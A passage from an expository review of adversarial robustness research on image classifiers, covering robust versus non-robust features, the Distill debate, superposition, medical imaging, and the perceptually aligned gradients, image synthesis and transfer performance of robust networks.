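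Standard training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features. In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, the network minimises the average of −y times a weighted sum of its features, so each feature contributes only the negative of its weight times its usefulness. Cross-entropy is more complicated, but standard training also computes it only on unchanged inputs, so it lacks the term that the min-max objective adds for how a feature behaves under attack.

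### A training set built from a robust network

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list these features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 against an l2 ball of radius 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
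3. Change the starting image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until the robust network's representation of it is close to its representation of x.
4. Store the result with the label of x.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the standard way.

The new images should contain the features that the robust network uses, matched to the right labels. Any other feature comes from the random starting image, so it should carry no information about the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network in step 1.

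| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the "robustified" images gave 48.2% robust accuracy at radius 0.25, although the new network was never trained on an attacked image. The result held for networks with a different architecture from the one used as the filter, so the images don't merely encode that network's parameters. The usual architectures and training algorithm therefore can't be the only cause of vulnerability, because changing only the data made the network much more robust.

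The robustness is only partial, and it looks weaker in later tests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robustified set and measured 18.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an l2 radius of 0.5. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested another replication with l-infinity attacks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their network kept 42.2% accuracy at a radius of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

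Crawford and colleagues found a likely reason by repeating the filtering with the new network as the filter. The images it produced mostly resembled their random starting images, as they do when the filter is a standard network. The new network apparently relied on non-robust features, even though its training images were meant to exclude them. A dataset determines which patterns predict the label, but a network can compute the same answer on those images in many ways, some of them brittle. Filtering the data once and then training normally is therefore probably not enough to impose the prior.

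### Images relabelled after a small change

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network, then used 100 PGD steps and an l2 radius of 0.5 to change each CIFAR-10 training image so that this network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They relabelled each image with that class, so a person would see, for example, an ordinary photograph of a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images in the standard way and tested it on unchanged photographs with their correct labels.

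They chose the wrong class in two ways. In the random-target set, each image gets a random class. In the fixed-target set, each image gets the class after its own in a fixed order, so all dogs, for example, are given the same wrong class. The second dataset, Restricted ImageNet, groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
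|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The second network classified new photographs far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, even though a person would call almost all of its training labels wrong. At least some of the changes must therefore add patterns that also occur in unchanged images of the target class. If the changes had only reflected quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing about real photographs from them.

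The random-target result might also be explained by robust features leaking into the training set. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning labels at random makes this feature uncorrelated with the label. But an attack that shifts it by 0.1 towards the assigned class creates a small correlation, and a network could learn to classify real cats and dogs from that.

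Robust features can't raise test accuracy when every image in a class is given the same wrong label. Suppose all cats are labelled "dog" and all dogs "cat", and a robust feature has the value 1 for cats. The attack lowers it only to 0.9, so the network learns that high values mean "dog", which is wrong on real photographs. A network that relied only on robust features would therefore score below chance. The 43.7% accuracy came from non-robust features, despite the errors that robust features caused.

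In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the difference by training a linear classifier on only ten linear features taken from a robust linear classifier. It scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random-target set, and 6.8% after training on the fixed-target set. The 23.5% is a lower bound on leakage, because a deep network could also pick up nonlinear robust features. The 6.8% is below chance, as expected if robust features mislead the classifier. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target result.

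Ilyas and colleagues also tested the fixed-target network against the shifted labels, which a network would predict if it had learned mainly from what people see in the images. It scored 16.2% on the shifted labels and 43.7% on the true ones. When they used a robust network to make the changes, the trained network scored 65.5% on the shifted labels and 5.8% on the true ones. Small changes that raise a robust network's score for the wrong class evidently don't add enough non-robust features to outweigh the visible content.

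Non-robust features may also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this set. We would expect this if both results depend on how many non-robust features an architecture shares with the ResNet-50.

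### What l2 training does to two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues analysed how an l2 adversary changes the balance between features, using a case that they could solve almost exactly. The two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ\*, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The model estimates the mean and covariance by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable. It then classifies x by the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ. If the measurements are uncorrelated, the weight on each is its mean divided by its variance. In the example with means (1, 0.1) and variances (1, 0.01), the weights are 1 and 10.

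The adversary tries to make each point as improbable as possible under the learned distribution, so it pushes the point away from the centre of its own class. Consider one measurement with true variance t and learned variance s, and let v be a point's deviation from its class mean. The adversary maximises (v + δ)²/s minus a price λ (lambda) times δ². The best change is

$$\delta=\frac{v}{\lambda s-1},$$

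which stretches every deviation by the factor λs/(λs − 1). The stretch is greatest where the learned variance is small. The trainer now sees data with variance t·(λs/(λs − 1))², and the best fit sets s equal to that. Solving for s gives

$$s=\tfrac12 t+\tfrac1\lambda+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda t+\tfrac14 t^2}.$$

Ilyas and colleagues' theorem states this for the whole covariance matrix, with I as the identity matrix:

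$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}.$$

The learned mean stays at its true value. A larger radius corresponds to a lower penalty λ, so 1/λ grows and the learned covariance moves from that of the data towards a multiple of the identity matrix. The identity has the same variance in every direction, just as the l2 ball has the same radius in every direction. Directions with little variance change the most, and a short step in these directions has a large effect on a standard classifier.

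With 1/λ = 0.1, the learned variance of the first measurement rises from 1 to 1.19, and the learned variance of the second rises from 0.01 to 0.137, almost fourteenfold. The new weights are 1/1.19 = 0.84 and 0.1/0.137 = 0.73.

| | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the raw measurements | 1 and 10 | 0.84 and 0.73 |
| Weights on the scaled features | 1.41 and 1.41 | 1.19 and 0.10 |
| l2 change that erases the average margin | 0.20 | 0.82 |
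| Clean accuracy | 92% | 86% |
| Robust accuracy, l2 radius 0.2 | 50% | 79% |

The second row puts both measurements on the same scale. Standard training gives the two equally useful features the same weight, while robust training gives the brittle one less than a tenth of the other's weight. The brittle feature still has some weight, so "prior" is a good word for the effect. The robust classifier's 86% is only slightly better than the 84% that the first measurement would achieve alone.

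The standard classifier has an average margin of 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 and weights of length √101 = 10.05, so an input change of length 2/10.05 = 0.20 can reduce that margin to zero. For the robust classifier, the required length is 0.91/1.11 = 0.82. The angle between the weights and the line joining the two class means is also smaller, at 35 degrees instead of 79. Ilyas and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this reduction in angle and offer it as a reason why the input gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

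In the real problem, the adversary moves every point by the same distance. The theorem covers a slightly easier version, which fixes only the average squared distance and requires the adversary to stretch all deviations in a given direction by the same factor. The two versions become identical only as the number of dimensions grows without limit, so the example with two measurements is an illustration. In that example, the adversary moves points by a root-mean-square distance of about 0.29. The theorem also restricts the learned covariance to a diagonal matrix and covers only small radii. The example's radius exceeds the rough limit in the proof, but its numbers satisfy the conditions for both the adversary and the trainer.

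A larger difference from deep networks is that this adversary tries to worsen the fit of the distribution, not to cause misclassification. It will push a point away from the decision boundary if that makes the point less probable. The theorem is best read as an illustration of the direction in which l2 training moves a model. The loss of accuracy is also not inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe another arrangement of two classes in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training produces one that is accurate but not robust.

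### Features or bugs?

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments. In one, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer called for a broader notion of robustness. Other commenters questioned what the experiments had found.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructed adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting parameters. Each attack step pushed the image towards the wrong class for the attacked network and towards the correct class for the other ten. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD at an l2 radius of 2.5, and the last two columns show the results of repeating the fixed-target experiment with each attack.

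| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples exploit flaws specific to the attacked network. They fooled that network almost every time but hardly ever fooled another one, and a network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true labels. The radius was five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so the PGD row isn't an exact replication. With l-infinity attacks of radius 8/255, even the network trained on PGD examples was more accurate on the shifted labels (40.4%) than on the true ones (23.7%). The preference for non-robust features in the original experiment evidently depends on the attack.

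Nakkiran also built a dataset with no brittle pattern to learn. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier resists l-infinity changes of up to 0.9. But a ResNet-18 that had fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, failed under changes of up to 0.01 on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so fitting the wrong labels caused the weakness.

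Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the flaws of individual networks won't be enough. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this. They also strengthen the link between transfer and features, because when the attack's examples no longer fooled other networks, those networks could no longer learn useful features from them.

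The definition of a non-robust feature is harder to defend. Goh points out that adding brittle noise to a robust, useful feature yields a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. If the two-measurement example also had a third measurement, pure noise with variance 0.01, then the first measurement plus ten times the third would be such a feature. Its usefulness is 0.58, all of it from the robust part, yet an adversary of radius 0.2 can reduce it to −0.58 by changing mostly the noise. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all real data and differs only on other inputs.

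Engstrom and colleagues accept Goh's point about the definition but argue that the fixed-target experiment rules out features that mix a robust part with noise. An attack on a mixed feature would flip the noise and leave the robust part indicating the original class. A network trained on the relabelled images would then link the robust part to the wrong label and fail on real photographs, but the actual network reached 43.7% accuracy. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses. Nakkiran's twins remain a problem for the view that robustness is a property of the data alone, and they are consistent with Crawford and colleagues' finding that brittle features return after training on robustified images.

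Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features are useful more broadly. They trained networks on robustified images and on images built from a standard network's features, using three methods that don't need labels: contrastive learning, which matches different views of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion modelling. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with original images. They repeated the test with ordinary supervised learning. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it was 0.67 and 0.13.

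Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that work for supervised learning but not for other kinds. This is partly unsurprising, because a method that never sees labels has little reason to preserve a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. The result is compatible with the claim by Ilyas and colleagues, which was only that non-robust features predict labels. It is also encouraging for anyone who wants general-purpose features, because the features that l2 adversarial training suppresses appear to be the less general ones.

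Crawford and colleagues estimated how often attacks use flaws of a single network and how often they use features that networks share. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and compared the copies' average output on an image before and after the attack. They then divided the difference by the typical difference between unchanged images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the attack changed the copies' output about as much as a real change of class would, which suggests that it used shared features. A value below 0.10 suggests that the attack used a flaw of one network, called an "adversarial bug". The table gives the share of bugs among successful attacks on CIFAR-10.

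| l-infinity radius | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Small attacks on a standard network therefore rely mostly on bugs, while larger ones rely almost entirely on shared features. Bugs account for a high share of the successful attacks on the robust network, but at 5/255 it resisted the attack on 78.8% of images, so bugs fooled it on only about 9% of all images. The cut-off of 0.10 is somewhat arbitrary, and a real feature that only one copy of the network learned would count as a bug.

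Crawford and colleagues looked for the smallest l2 change that manipulates the features shared between copies. Its average length was 0.38 for standard networks and 1.61 for adversarially trained ones. They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against small worst-case changes to the parameters instead of the input. It cut the share of bugs at radius 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% but left the average length for shared features at 0.38. So a training method can remove many bugs without making the features less brittle, but adversarial training also makes them less brittle.

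### Superposition

Superposition is one account of how a network stores so many features and why changing one would affect another. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, with each feature corresponding to a direction in activation space. When features outnumber dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This works well on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at once, which keeps the interference small.

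An adversary can make the interference from many small changes add up. Suppose 400 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.02 is a change of length 0.02 × √400 = 0.4, and it raises the target by 400 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.8. A change of the same length along the target feature itself would raise it by only 0.4.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that the vulnerability of small artificial networks to adversarial examples rises with the number of features per dimension, but left open how much this matters in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link in both directions, using networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable, although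 vulnerability dipped where features shared a dimension in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average interference between features was half as large in the robust one.

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis had evidence only that robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations as combinations of a few features, on Salman and colleagues' ImageNet networks. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoder reconstructed its activations, which suggests less superposition. But this measure is indirect, and activations that vary along fewer directions might also be easier to reconstruct.

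Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They explain the relabelled-data result by proposing that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) makes the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The two-measurement example shows why it isn't necessary, because a standard classifier is vulnerable there even with two dimensions for only two features.

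In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial tasks, the directions found by PGD had a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with those predicted from the overlaps (1 would be a perfect match). As the networks' arrangements of features became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. This adds a mechanism to Ilyas and colleagues' account. The data determine which features are worth learning, and correlations in the data influence how the network arranges them.

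Elimadi (August 2026) proposed in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that robust networks have less superposition because they drop their non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of small network with 100 artificial features, 30 strong (values up to 6) and 70 weak (values up to 0.2). Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. Standard training dropped none at two of these levels.

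The experiment's design makes this result less surprising. The attack radius was a tenth of the average input length, or about 1, which is five times the largest value of a weak feature, so the adversary could overwrite any weak feature. Elimadi also chose a range of sparsity in which robust networks consistently drop more features, and the task was reconstruction, not classification. Still, the experiment illustrates the prior clearly, because training removed the features that the adversary could overwrite, and those features differed from the others only in being weak.

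### Faint signals in medical images

Suppressing patterns too faint for people to see seems reasonable for photographs of dogs and trucks, because people define those classes by looking, but a diagnosis may depend on facts about tissue that the eye can't pick out. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelled-data experiment on five sets of small medical images, including CT scans, chest X-rays and microscope slides, changing the images within an l-infinity ball of radius 4/255.

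Networks trained on the relabelled images did much better than chance on all five tasks. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue slides with nine classes, balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, it was 81.6%, compared with 50%. Mouton and colleagues used random targets, so Goh's objection applies and leaked robust features may account for part of these scores.

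They also trained robust networks with the TRADES loss and tested all the networks on images with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and altered contrast. OCTMNIST contains scans of the retina.

| Dataset and network | Balanced accuracy, ordinary images | Balanced accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| PathMNIST, robust | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OCTMNIST, standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
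| OCTMNIST, robust | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Robust training lost 10 to 12 points on ordinary images in these two datasets and gained 21 to 33 points on corrupted ones. It helped on corrupted images in every dataset except the pneumonia X-rays, or four of the five. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the choice of training method should depend on where the network will be used. Standard training may be better if new images will closely resemble the training images, and robust training if they will not. Training the standard networks on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers didn't try this.

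The lost accuracy could have come from real signs of disease or from artifacts of how a laboratory stained or scanned its samples. The corruption test can't separate the two, because blur erases fine patterns whatever their origin. Images from other hospitals would be more informative, because real signs of disease should still predict the diagnosis there, while artifacts of one laboratory's scanner should not. If much of the lost signal turned out to be real, the l2 or l-infinity ball would be the wrong perturbation set for the task, even though no doctor could see the changes inside it.

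## Inspecting and reusing the learned features

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether training against perturbations within a small l2 ball gives a network features that people would recognise. In their main tests, they chose a target representation and searched for an image that produces it. They ran each search on a standard and a robust ResNet-50, whose representation has 2,048 coordinates. They trained the robust networks at an l2 radius of 3 and measured robust accuracy with PGD at the same radius.

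| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet, robust | 57.90% | 35.16% |
| Restricted ImageNet, standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet, robust | 92.39% | 81.91% |

Most of the published pictures come from Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes. The results on full ImageNet looked nearly identical, although robust training lowered clean accuracy there by 18 percentage points.

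### Matching another image's representation

The first test starts from a source image x₁ and changes it until its representation R matches that of a target image x₂:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

Engstrom and colleagues took 10,000 gradient steps of length 1 and let the image move up to an l2 distance of 1,000 from the source. Two images of this size can be at most 388 apart, so the limit has no effect and the search can replace the whole picture. The objective doesn't reward a natural-looking result.

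On a standard network, the search matches the target's representation closely, but the image usually still looks like the source. Two pictures that look completely different to a person can therefore have almost the same representation. On a robust network, the result shares the target's main visual features, though not every detail. This happened whether the search started from different photographs or from random noise. It also worked for artificial patterns and for targets from classes outside the training set, so a network trained to distinguish nine kinds of animal had kept a good deal of general visual information.

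In a quantitative version of the test, Engstrom and colleagues restricted the search to a ball around the source and recorded how close it could get to the target's representation. The search found a close match within a small ball for the standard network, but for the robust network it needed a ball much larger than the training radius. Training at radius 3 therefore changed the network's behaviour far outside that radius, which the objective doesn't require. The measurement shows only that a close match requires a large change to the image when the network is robust. The claim that this change makes the image look like the target rests on visual judgement.

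Later work has repeated the test on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used a plain search on a robust image encoder to recover subjects, colours and even small lettering from only 640 numbers. The same search on ordinary CLIP gave uninterpretable images. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tried to recover 100 photo captions from their text embeddings. Robust text encoders did best on all four measures, including the share of the original words recovered. Counting words doesn't require judging how a picture looks, so this result is useful support for the effect, although it concerns text rather than images.

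Researchers can also measure how far an attack moves a network's representation. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) did this for 48 small MNIST networks. At the three larger of five radii, the defence that lost the least accuracy to the attack used to train it had the least stable representation of the three. However, that attack was weak. It lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 points, while the fast gradient sign method lowered it by 23.2 points at the same nominal radius. The reversed ranking may therefore reflect the unequal tests more than the representations. In all 45 comparisons, the defended networks' representations moved no further than the standard network's.

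### Interpolating, visualising and adding features

To interpolate between two images, Engstrom and colleagues mix their representations and search for an image that matches the mixture:

$$\min_{x}\;\lVert \lambda R(x_1)+(1-\lambda)R(x_2)-R(x)\rVert_2 .$$

Increasing λ from 0 to 1 in equal steps gives a sequence of images from x₂ to x₁. With a robust network, the intermediate images look plausible, whereas averaging the pixels leaves both pictures faintly visible on top of each other. With a standard network, the intermediate images look much like the pixel averages from which the search starts.

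Feature visualisation raises a single coordinate i of the representation as far as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; R(x_0+\delta)_i .$$

Here the search takes 200 steps of length 1, so it can travel almost 70 times the training radius. Raising a coordinate is easy on a standard network, but the result tends to look like the starting image or to contain patterns that are hard to identify. On the robust network, raising a given coordinate produced the same recognisable pattern whether the search started from different photographs or from noise. The test photographs with the highest values of that coordinate also contained the pattern, which suggests that the pattern raises the coordinate in ordinary photographs and isn't just a product of the search.

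The same search can add a feature to a photograph if it stops early. Engstrom and colleagues stopped it as soon as the chosen coordinate exceeded all the others. With this rule of thumb, they added stripes or red limbs to animals and left the rest of the picture recognisable.

Nearly all of this evidence consists of pictures. Some show randomly chosen images and coordinates, which reduces the risk of cherry-picking, but Engstrom and colleagues didn't measure how often viewers could name a feature or agree on it. Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, seem right to prefer "human-recognizable" to "interpretable" for such results, on the grounds that a recognisable picture doesn't explain how the network reached its decision.

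### Why the gradients look like objects

Each of these searches follows gradients, so the explanation must lie in the gradients themselves. Tsipras and colleagues had plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel as an image. The image looks like noise for a standard network but traces parts of the object for a robust one. Many researchers call the robust network's gradients perceptually aligned gradients.

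Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equal in real photographs. Linear classifiers with weights (1, 1) and (11, −9) then give the same output on every photograph, because both compute twice the shared brightness. We therefore can't distinguish them using ordinary test data. A linear classifier's gradient with respect to its input is its list of weights, and the second classifier's gradient is mostly a contrast between the pixels, (10, −10), that never occurs in real photographs. An l2 adversary with radius 0.1 can change the first classifier's output by up to 0.14 and the second's by up to 1.42, so robust training favours the first.

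Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, generalise this idea. They assume that natural images lie on a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. At any photograph, a small change u splits into a part along the surface and a part u_off at right angles to it. They prove that for very small Gaussian noise

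$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}}f(x)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_2^2}.$$

The left side is the share of the output's sensitivity that comes from off-manifold changes, and the right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. For the weights (11, −9), both shares are 200/202, or 99%. For (1, 1), both are zero. A network that ignores off-manifold changes therefore has gradients that point along the manifold, towards other plausible images.

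The l2 ball itself has no preferred direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that this effect comes from combining robustness with accuracy. To classify photographs, a network has to respond to some changes along the manifold, and making it insensitive to those changes raises its loss. Responding to off-manifold changes doesn't help it classify the training images, so robust training can remove that sensitivity with little increase in loss.

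Backgrounds vary along the manifold too, so a gradient can lie on it and still highlight the background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, the part of an image that carries information about the label, from the distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier point only along the signal. To test this on trained networks, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST digits. Both the standard and the robust network reacted less to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust one.

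In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at many levels of robustness, using PGD, noise or a gradient penalty. They measured how closely each network's gradient resembled the direction that makes the image more probable according to a diffusion model. As robustness rose from zero, sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell, sensitivity along the manifold hardly changed, and the resemblance increased. Beyond some point, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and both accuracy and resemblance dropped. Recognisable gradients therefore need a moderate radius, and a designer could use the peak in resemblance to help choose one.

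Srinivas and colleagues don't prove that robust training makes deep networks insensitive off the manifold, and they estimate the manifold with another neural network. Their measure of resemblance, LPIPS, also relies on a neural network, comparing activations in AlexNet, though it agrees well with human judgements.

Helland and VanHoudnos offer the simpler explanation that adversarial training within a small ball in effect adds a gradient penalty to the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss orients the decision boundary, and the penalty makes the network's output smooth, so the search is less likely to get stuck far from real images. In their examples, other smoothness penalties also produce recognisable changes. Srinivas and colleagues likewise found the same pattern with a gradient penalty and with noise. The effect seems to need a network that is both smooth and accurate, and PGD is only one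 way to train such a network.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the set of all images that a network assigns to a concept. It reports that this set has far too many dimensions, and that samples from CLIP's set for "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise. More robust networks have sets with fewer dimensions, so a random image is further from the set and a search has to change it more before the network assigns it to the concept.

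### Making images with one classifier

If a robust network's gradients point towards plausible images, following them for long enough should produce such images. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested this with l2-trained ResNet-50s in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. For each class, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the training images and drew a blurry random image from it. They then took 60 PGD steps of length 1 to raise the probability of the class. On ImageNet, the image could move an l2 distance of up to 40 from its start, 13 times the training radius.

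The table compares the results with BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier confidently recognises each image and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value is better.

| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
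|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 11.2 | 331.9 | not reported |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

The FID is a fairer measure than the Inception Score for these pictures. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, so the classifier behind the Inception Score is likely to be overconfident about them. Some of what appears in the final pictures also comes from the starting images, which supply typical colours and a rough layout. It is still surprising that a network trained only to classify, with about 45% accuracy, can produce recognisable pictures of 1,000 classes.

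The same method can edit images with small changes to the objective. Penalising changes outside a chosen region lets it fill in a missing patch or paint a single feature, such as grass, onto part of a picture. To sharpen a small image, the search starts from an enlarged copy and stays close to it. This gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of pixel accuracy) of 21.53, slightly better than the 21.30 from standard interpolation.

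A classifier robustly trained on horses and zebras with an l-infinity ball failed to turn zebras into plausible horses, apparently because it had associated horses with blue sky. Robust training had removed faint patterns but left a large, easily visible background cue that predicted the label.

Dedicated generators have long overtaken this method, but robust classifiers still help steer them. A classifier's gradient can push each step of a diffusion model towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a robust classifier for this because changes that follow a standard classifier's gradient tend to be imperceptible and meaningless. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still trains a robust classifier for the same reason. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses an l2-robust ResNet-50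 with radius 3 to define distances between images, so that the shortest path from one class to another passes through realistic images.

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) suggests why robust classifiers fall short as generators. The paper assigns each input an energy, which is lower for inputs that are more probable under the model. Adversarial training narrows the energy gap between real and attacked images, but narrowing the gap between real and generated images takes a different kind of training. The paper combines the two.

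### Transfer to new tasks

Features can also be judged by how accurate they make a classifier on other tasks. Salman and colleagues reused standard and robust ImageNet networks with four architectures on 12 classification datasets. In the simpler of their two designs, they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its representations of images from the new dataset. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

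| Dataset | Standard | l2 radius 3 | Best robust network (its radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9% | 79.4% | 79.4% (3) |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% (3) |
| Aircraft models | 37.3% | 39.3% | 41.8% (1) |
| Caltech-101, objects | 89.0% | 87.4% | 91.1% (1) |
| Car models | 44.5% | 40.3% | 47.3% (0.5) |
| Flowers | 91.3% | 86.5% | 91.3% (0.1) |
| SUN397, scenes | 54.7% | 49.3% | 54.8% (0.01) |
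| Food | 65.5% | 58.9% | 66.0% (0.05) |
| Caltech-256, objects | 82.2% | 75.4% | 82.5% (0.05) |
| Pet breeds | 90.9% | 82.5% | 91.3% (0.03) |
| Textures | 68.1% | 59.6% | 70.2% (0.01) |
| Bird species | 48.4% | 37.1% | 49.2% (0.1) |

The gains on the two CIFAR datasets are very large, particularly for a network that is 13 points less accurate on ImageNet. But radius 3, which produced Engstrom and colleagues' recognisable pictures, made transfer worse on nine of the 12 datasets, so the most recognisable features aren't the most useful for every task. Transfer worsened most for bird species, probably because telling them apart depends on fine detail.

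When Salman and colleagues shrank the images and enlarged them again to remove fine detail, the radius-3 ResNet-50 beat the standard one on all 12 datasets. On pet breeds, for example, it scored 69.4% against 54.0%. This supports their explanation, but standard networks may just cope worse with blur.

In their main comparison, Salman and colleagues compare the best standard network with the best robust network across architectures, and the robust features do at least as well on every dataset. Outside CIFAR, the gains range from almost nothing on textures, pets and flowers to 6.8 points on cars. Several of them depend on the widest network, a ResNet-50 with layers four times as wide, trained at a tiny radius. Its CIFAR-10 transfer accuracy rose from 79.8% to 89.9% at radius 0.01, while that of a network half as wide went from 81.3% to 81.0%. Such a small radius seems unlikely to have changed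 the features of one network and not the other, so some other difference between the training runs may explain part of the gain. The results for the standard-width ResNet-50 seem a safer guide, and they show little benefit on many of the datasets.

In the second design, Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network on the new dataset. The robust networks' advantage shrank to 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and at most 1.4 points elsewhere, with no clear difference on cars, flowers and pets. Robust networks were also better starting points for detecting and outlining objects, but on one detection dataset the best of 12 robust networks was compared with a single standard one.

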